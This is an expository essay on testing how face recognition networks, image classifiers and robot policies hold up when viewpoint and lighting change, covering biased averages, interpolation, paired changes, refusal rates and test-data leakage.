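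*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduced a policy (a program that controls a robot) that succeeded in 98.3 per cent of tasks with changed lighting and 69.7 per cent of tasks with a moved camera. If there were nine lighting tasks for every camera task, the average over these two changes would be 95 per cent. With the opposite mix, it would be 73 per cent. Weighting all seven of the policy's scores by the official number of tasks of each type gives about 81 per cent, which doesn't show that the policy fails nearly a third of the time when the camera moves.

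### Unfamiliar viewpoints since 2018

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues tested a deep network called Inception-v3 on computer-generated pictures of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light. The network had learned from the 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. The researchers first showed it each object upright, from 12 directions and at three distances. It named 83 per cent of these views correctly, slightly more than its 77 per cent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They then rotated and moved the objects at random, and for the median object the network was right only 3 per cent of the time.

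The 3 per cent figure calls for the same caution as FaceIt's 89 per cent. Random placement makes some objects tiny by putting them far from the camera, and random rotation gives an overturned bus as much weight as an upright one. The mix of poses and distances on a road is very different. A second experiment is easier to interpret, because Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network recognised and changed one quantity at a time. Typically, a forward or backward tilt of about 8 degrees was enough to cause an error.

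They also tried bright, medium and dark lighting. The network's accuracy typically differed by no more than 2.3 percentage points between the three, but this doesn't show that it was robust to lighting, because accuracy was already near 3 per cent and could hardly fall further. To measure the effect of lighting, they would have had to vary it on views that the network could otherwise recognise.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to photograph household objects at home, with a program randomly choosing the room, the object's rotation and one of three camera angles. They kept 50,000 pictures. Six networks published between 2012 and 2018 performed 40 to 45 per cent worse on these pictures than on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Chairs in photographs shared online mostly stand upright in rooms where chairs belong, so ImageNet resembles a gallery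 of frontal faces more than its size suggests.

Barbu and colleagues attributed much of the drop in accuracy to the three things they had randomised. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. These gaps are probably too large, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each kind of object and then averaged the ranks. Each kind has about 160 pictures, or about 40 for each of the four rooms. Even if the rooms were equally difficult, chance would usually produce a gap of more than ten points between the best and the worst. The ranking affects how much of the drop is attributed to each cause, but not the size of the overall drop.

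The networks in both studies are now old, and their scores do not show what current ones can do. But robot policies from the past two years show a similar weakness. Six of the ten that Fei and colleagues tested succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of the ordinary LIBERO tasks. The same six succeeded in 4 to 60 per cent when the camera view changed and in 59 to 92 per cent when the lighting changed. As with faces, changing the viewpoint reduced success more than changing the light. Newer policies do better under both changes, but camera changes still affect them more. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports success rates of 60.9 per cent for its own policy under camera changes and 86.8 per cent under lighting changes.

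LIBERO-Plus includes both small and large camera changes. Some turn the camera in place by 2 to 10 degrees, while others double its distance from the scene or move it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. An average over all of them has the same defect as an average over FaceIt's cameras.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also have trouble with viewpoint. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) describes a test in which these models compare a picture with a demonstration to judge how far a task has progressed. Most did substantially worse when the picture and the demonstration came from different viewpoints, and the drop was largest for small and medium-sized models. Prompting the models to reason in steps did little for the weaker ones. It modestly improved strong models such as GPT-5 when the viewpoints differed, but often made them worse when the viewpoints matched.

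### Between the training points and beyond them

Learned systems can fail inside the range of their training pictures as well as outside it. FaceIt's collapse beyond about 32 degrees is a good reason to test outside the range. But when Belhumeur and colleagues added strongly lit training pictures, a system with four eigenfaces made more errors at 45 degrees, now inside the training range, than it had when that angle lay outside. An evaluator who tested only extrapolation would have missed this higher error rate.

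Testing in small steps can reveal failures both between the training views and beyond them. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes such a test for robots, in which a simulated camera swings around the robot's base from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 5, much like the row of cameras at Carnegie Mellon. At viewpoints absent from its training, a recent policy called GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 28.4 per cent of attempts, and a proposed repair raised this to only 38.4 per cent. Plotting success by angle can separate the two kinds of failure, which a single average for all unseen viewpoints can't do.

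Retraining a policy on the kinds of variation used in a test changes what the test measures. Fei and colleagues used their program for varying LIBERO tasks to produce over 20,000 extra demonstrations, and retrained a policy on them. Its success rate with a changed camera view rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. The gain suggests that the policy had failed because its training examples weren't varied enough. However, the same procedure had generated the training and test variations, so the new score mostly measures interpolation. Testing extrapolation would require moving the camera in a way that the program never did.

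The extra demonstrations also helped unevenly. They raised the total score by nearly 12 points, but more than half of that gain came from the camera and image-noise tasks. When the robot arm started from an unusual position, the success rate rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

A test can also fall inside the training range in one respect and outside it in another. Alcorn and colleagues retrained an older network, AlexNet, on pictures of their 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. On new random poses of the same objects, the error rate fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent. On seven other objects of the same kinds, it was still 89.2 per cent. The network had learned what these particular buses and cars look like from odd angles, but very little of that carried over to other buses and cars. Current face recognition networks do apply what they have learned to new faces, but they were trained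 on far more than 30 examples. An evaluator can only find out whether a network generalises in this way by testing it on objects or people that were not in the training pictures.

### Two changes at once

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 per cent of tasks under ordinary conditions, 80 per cent under new lighting and 60 per cent with the camera moved. If each change spoils the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, the success rate with both should be

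s₁₂ = s₁s₂/s₀ = 0.80 × 0.60/0.95 = 0.51,

where s₀ is the ordinary rate and s₁ and s₂ are the rates with one change. Single tests are enough to predict the result of a combined test only if this formula holds.

Fei and colleagues checked it for a policy called OpenVLA-OFT. They took six kinds of change, including light and camera position, applied them singly and in pairs, and recorded the success rate over 2,000 trials. Their measure of the interaction is a covariance, calculated among the successful trials. Multiplied out, it has the same sign as

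s₀s₁₂ − s₁s₂,

so a negative value means that the pair does more harm than the formula predicts. They found consistently negative values. Most of the face recognition results for sunglasses combined with a side light had pointed the same way, with a PCA system and about 58 people. The robot experiment had far more trials but covered a single policy.

Averages from tests of one change at a time also hide which conditions cause the failures. FaceIt identified 91 per cent of frontal faces across the flashes in the dark room, and 93 per cent of faces photographed in ordinary light by the camera below the frontal one. An evaluator who multiplied the two would expect about 85 per cent with both changes and would not be concerned. Gross and colleagues found that FaceIt had trouble mainly with pairs of pictures whose flashes were far apart, as happens when a person is enrolled under one lamp and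 filmed under another.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Seven changes, each either present or absent, give 128 combinations, and testing each change at different strengths multiplies the number further. But seven changes form only 21 pairs. Testing every pair is practical and would have caught the interactions found so far, although it won't reveal a failure that needs three changes at once.

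### Refusals count

A system that can answer "unknown" can have different error rates depending on how often it does so. In the 1991 lighting experiment, Turk and Pentland's system avoided all errors only by rejecting 19 per cent of the pictures. Reporting the error rate without the rejection rate would make the method look perfect.

The retraining experiment by Alcorn and colleagues illustrates how a confidence threshold can reduce wrong answers without adding right ones. Before retraining, AlexNet misnamed 99.8 per cent of the random views of the seven objects kept out of training, and it was more than 70 per cent confident in 48 per cent of those errors. If it had refused to answer below that level of confidence, the share of views it misnamed would have fallen by about half, while the share it named correctly would have stayed at 0.2 per cent or less.

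Whether a refusal is acceptable depends on what happens next. A passport office can take another photograph. Alcorn and colleagues point out that a self-driving car gains little by declining to name an object in the road, because it still has to respond to the object. An evaluator should therefore report, for each condition, what percentage of the test images the system got right, got wrong and refused. Results for each condition are needed because a system that refuses only 5 per cent of images overall could still be refusing almost every face in profile.

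### Keeping the test pictures out of training

The FERET evaluators kept many of their pictures secret, whereas anyone can download ObjectNet's pictures and is trusted to obey a ban on training on them. Each ObjectNet picture has a red border one pixel wide, so that researchers can search training collections for copies.

Barbu and colleagues broke their own rule once to see how much it mattered. They took a network that was right on 29 per cent of the pictures and retrained its last layer on a few ObjectNet pictures of each kind of object. Eight pictures per kind raised its accuracy to 39 per cent, 16 to 45 and 64 to 50. On eleven other collections, eight pictures typically add about 37 points. ObjectNet is therefore harder to learn from a few examples than most collections, but a developer who trained on eight of its pictures per kind could still gain 10 points with a change that might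 not help on other photographs.

Hidden test data guards against adjusting a system to the test, but the evaluator still has to include the difficult conditions. The published results of FERET's 1996 test came from pictures that were partly secret and entirely frontal, so a system could have earned its score without being adjusted to the test and still failed on every turned head.

### Finding out which cue a system uses

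Fisherfaces achieved their lowest error rate in the Yale tests by relying on the outline of the head, but no one could tell this from the error rate alone. Testers can find such a cue by removing it, as Belhumeur and colleagues did by cropping the images more closely, or by changing it while keeping everything else the same.

Covering parts of the face had a similar use. With a light on the left, FaceIt identified 96 per cent of people in the AR database and the PCA system 81 per cent. When people wore sunglasses, FaceIt identified only 10 per cent and the PCA system 48 per cent. When they wore scarves, FaceIt identified 81 per cent and the PCA system 27 per cent. FaceIt evidently depended heavily on the region around the eyes, and the PCA system more on the lower face, which matters to anyone buying a system for a place where people often wear goggles or scarves.

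Rewriting the instructions lowered the robot policies' success rates less than most other changes, but OpenVLA-OFT coped with the rewriting because it was largely ignoring the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to keep fetching the original object.

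Fei and colleagues examined lighting in the same way. Several policies receive images from two cameras, one showing the scene from outside and one on the robot's wrist. When they replaced the outside image with plain black, three such policies still succeeded in 43.0, 43.6 and 67.3 per cent of tasks. They concluded that the close-up view from the wrist, which changes less with the lighting, explains much of the apparent robustness to light. If so, a good lighting score would not apply to a robot without a wrist camera.

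These checks can only test for a cue that somebody already suspects. A blank instruction is an obvious test for a system that takes instructions. The outline of a head is a less obvious cue to suspect, and many cues in a large network may have no name.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under change?

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if a system's score on an ordinary test predicted its performance in new conditions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained large numbers of models, from simple nearest-neighbour matching to deep networks, and tested each on pictures like its training pictures and on pictures from a shifted distribution. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points usually fell close to a straight line.

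The line appears most clearly when each accuracy is replaced by its probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. Suppose a change of lighting lowers every model's probit by exactly 1. A model that scored 97.7 per cent on the ordinary test then scores 84 per cent, and one that scored 84 per cent scores 50. The line fits perfectly and the better model stays ahead, even though both get much worse.

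Miller and colleagues measure the fit by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. Among 39 models that estimate the pose of household objects in computer-generated pictures, R² was 0.975 when the lighting and surface textures changed. They also tested models on wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, where the angle, light and background all differ. There, R² was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among models that were not. The pattern on ObjectNet is similar: networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores stayed about as wide.

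D'Amour and colleagues argue the opposite, that models with equal scores on an ordinary test can behave very differently under a shift. They call this underspecification, because the training data and the ordinary test do not determine which of several solutions a model has learned. Miller and colleagues themselves report a case in which they trained models to detect tumours in pictures of tissue and tested them on pictures from a hospital absent from the training set. Models that were all 95 per cent accurate on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent on the new one. Averaging the results for each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the differences.

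The 2025 robot results contain evidence for both sides. If we rank Fei and colleagues' ten policies by ordinary success rate and again by success under new lighting, the two orders are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be complete agreement and 0 none). With a changed camera view, the correlation is 0.59. π₀-fast, the policy that handled the camera changes best, came eighth on the ordinary test. These correlations are rough because there are only ten policies and several are variants of one another.

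Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT had similar success rates on ordinary tasks. The version with a wrist camera and an outside camera succeeded in 97.1 per cent of them, and the version with only the outside camera succeeded in 95.3 per cent. When the outside camera moved, their success rates fell to 59.7 and 16.8 per cent. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the ordinary scores alone, though anyone who knew about the wrist camera might have.

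Three early face recognition systems also ranked in opposite orders on lighting and on sunglasses. In the PIE lighting tests with the room lights on, the PCA system identified 89 per cent, Fisherfaces 96 and FaceIt 100. In the dark room the rates were 61, 69 and 91 per cent respectively. With sunglasses, PCA identified 48 per cent, Fisherfaces 45 and FaceIt 10.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A line is likely when the models differ mainly in how well they have learned the same task from the same pictures, and the shift makes that task harder in a general way. The line breaks down when the models rely on different cues and the shift removes one of them. An evaluator usually doesn't know beforehand which case applies. Even if there is a line, someone has to test several models under the shift to find its slope and height. After that, ordinary accuracy can reasonably stand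 in for further tests of similar models under the same shift.

The ordinary test also becomes less useful as scores rise. Once six policies all score between 94 and 98 per cent, their ranking depends on a handful of tasks and is a poor basis for choosing the one that will still work after the camera is moved.

### Where the comparison with faces breaks down

Pose and lighting are unusually convenient to test. Three angles describe the direction of a head, and two more describe the direction of a lamp. Evaluators knew in advance that both would vary, and they could measure how far a test picture was from the nearest training picture. Very few inputs to a language model or an autonomous software agent can be described this way.

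LIBERO-Plus contains both kinds of variation. Its camera changes are measured in degrees, but its rewritten instructions are only grouped by type, such as adding irrelevant chatter or replacing an object's name with a description. No scale measures how far a rewritten sentence is from the original, or whether one sentence lies between two others, so the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is no longer exact for language. Agents add another difficulty because their actions affect what they see next. A robot that knocks over a cup may face a scene that none of its demonstrations contained and that no list of starting conditions would have included.

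The systems also differ. An eigenface system computes weighted sums of pixels and might have learned from only 16 pictures, so its failures could have been peculiar to simple methods with little data. Later evidence suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because Inception-v3 was nonlinear and trained on many pictures, yet still failed on unusual poses. But scale and variety have closed gaps that looked fundamental. Face recognition networks can now match most faces seen in profile, and larger vision-language models lose less accuracy when the viewpoint changes. A weakness found in one generation of systems is therefore worth testing for in the next, though it is only weak evidence that the next generation has it.

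Similar failures can also have different causes. Eigenfaces failed on turned heads because features moved to other pixels. A robot with a displaced camera has that problem too, but it must also turn positions in the image into movements of its arm. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* attributes part of the trouble to policies that express every movement in one fixed set of coordinates. Its own policy uses coordinates that depend on what the robot sees. The mathematics of eigenfaces would not have suggested this change, which improved results most on the camera and starting-position tasks.

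Some of the rules need no list of conditions and apply to a language model unchanged. An evaluator can keep the test questions out of the training data, count refusals alongside wrong answers, and remove a suspected cue to see whether the answers change. The evaluator can also still report results by condition, but someone has to choose the categories and may leave out an important one. Evaluators can test only a sample of changes in pairs, because nobody can list all the changes.

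A weaker form of the rule about testing outside the training range still holds. Hospitals can't be ordered on a scale as angles can, yet with the tumour pictures, leaving one hospital out of the training data exposed differences that the ordinary test had missed. An evaluator could leave out a language, a type of document or a whole kind of task in the same way. This works only if the evaluator knows what the system was trained on, which is easy to arrange with 16 photographs of faces and very hard with text collected from much of the web.
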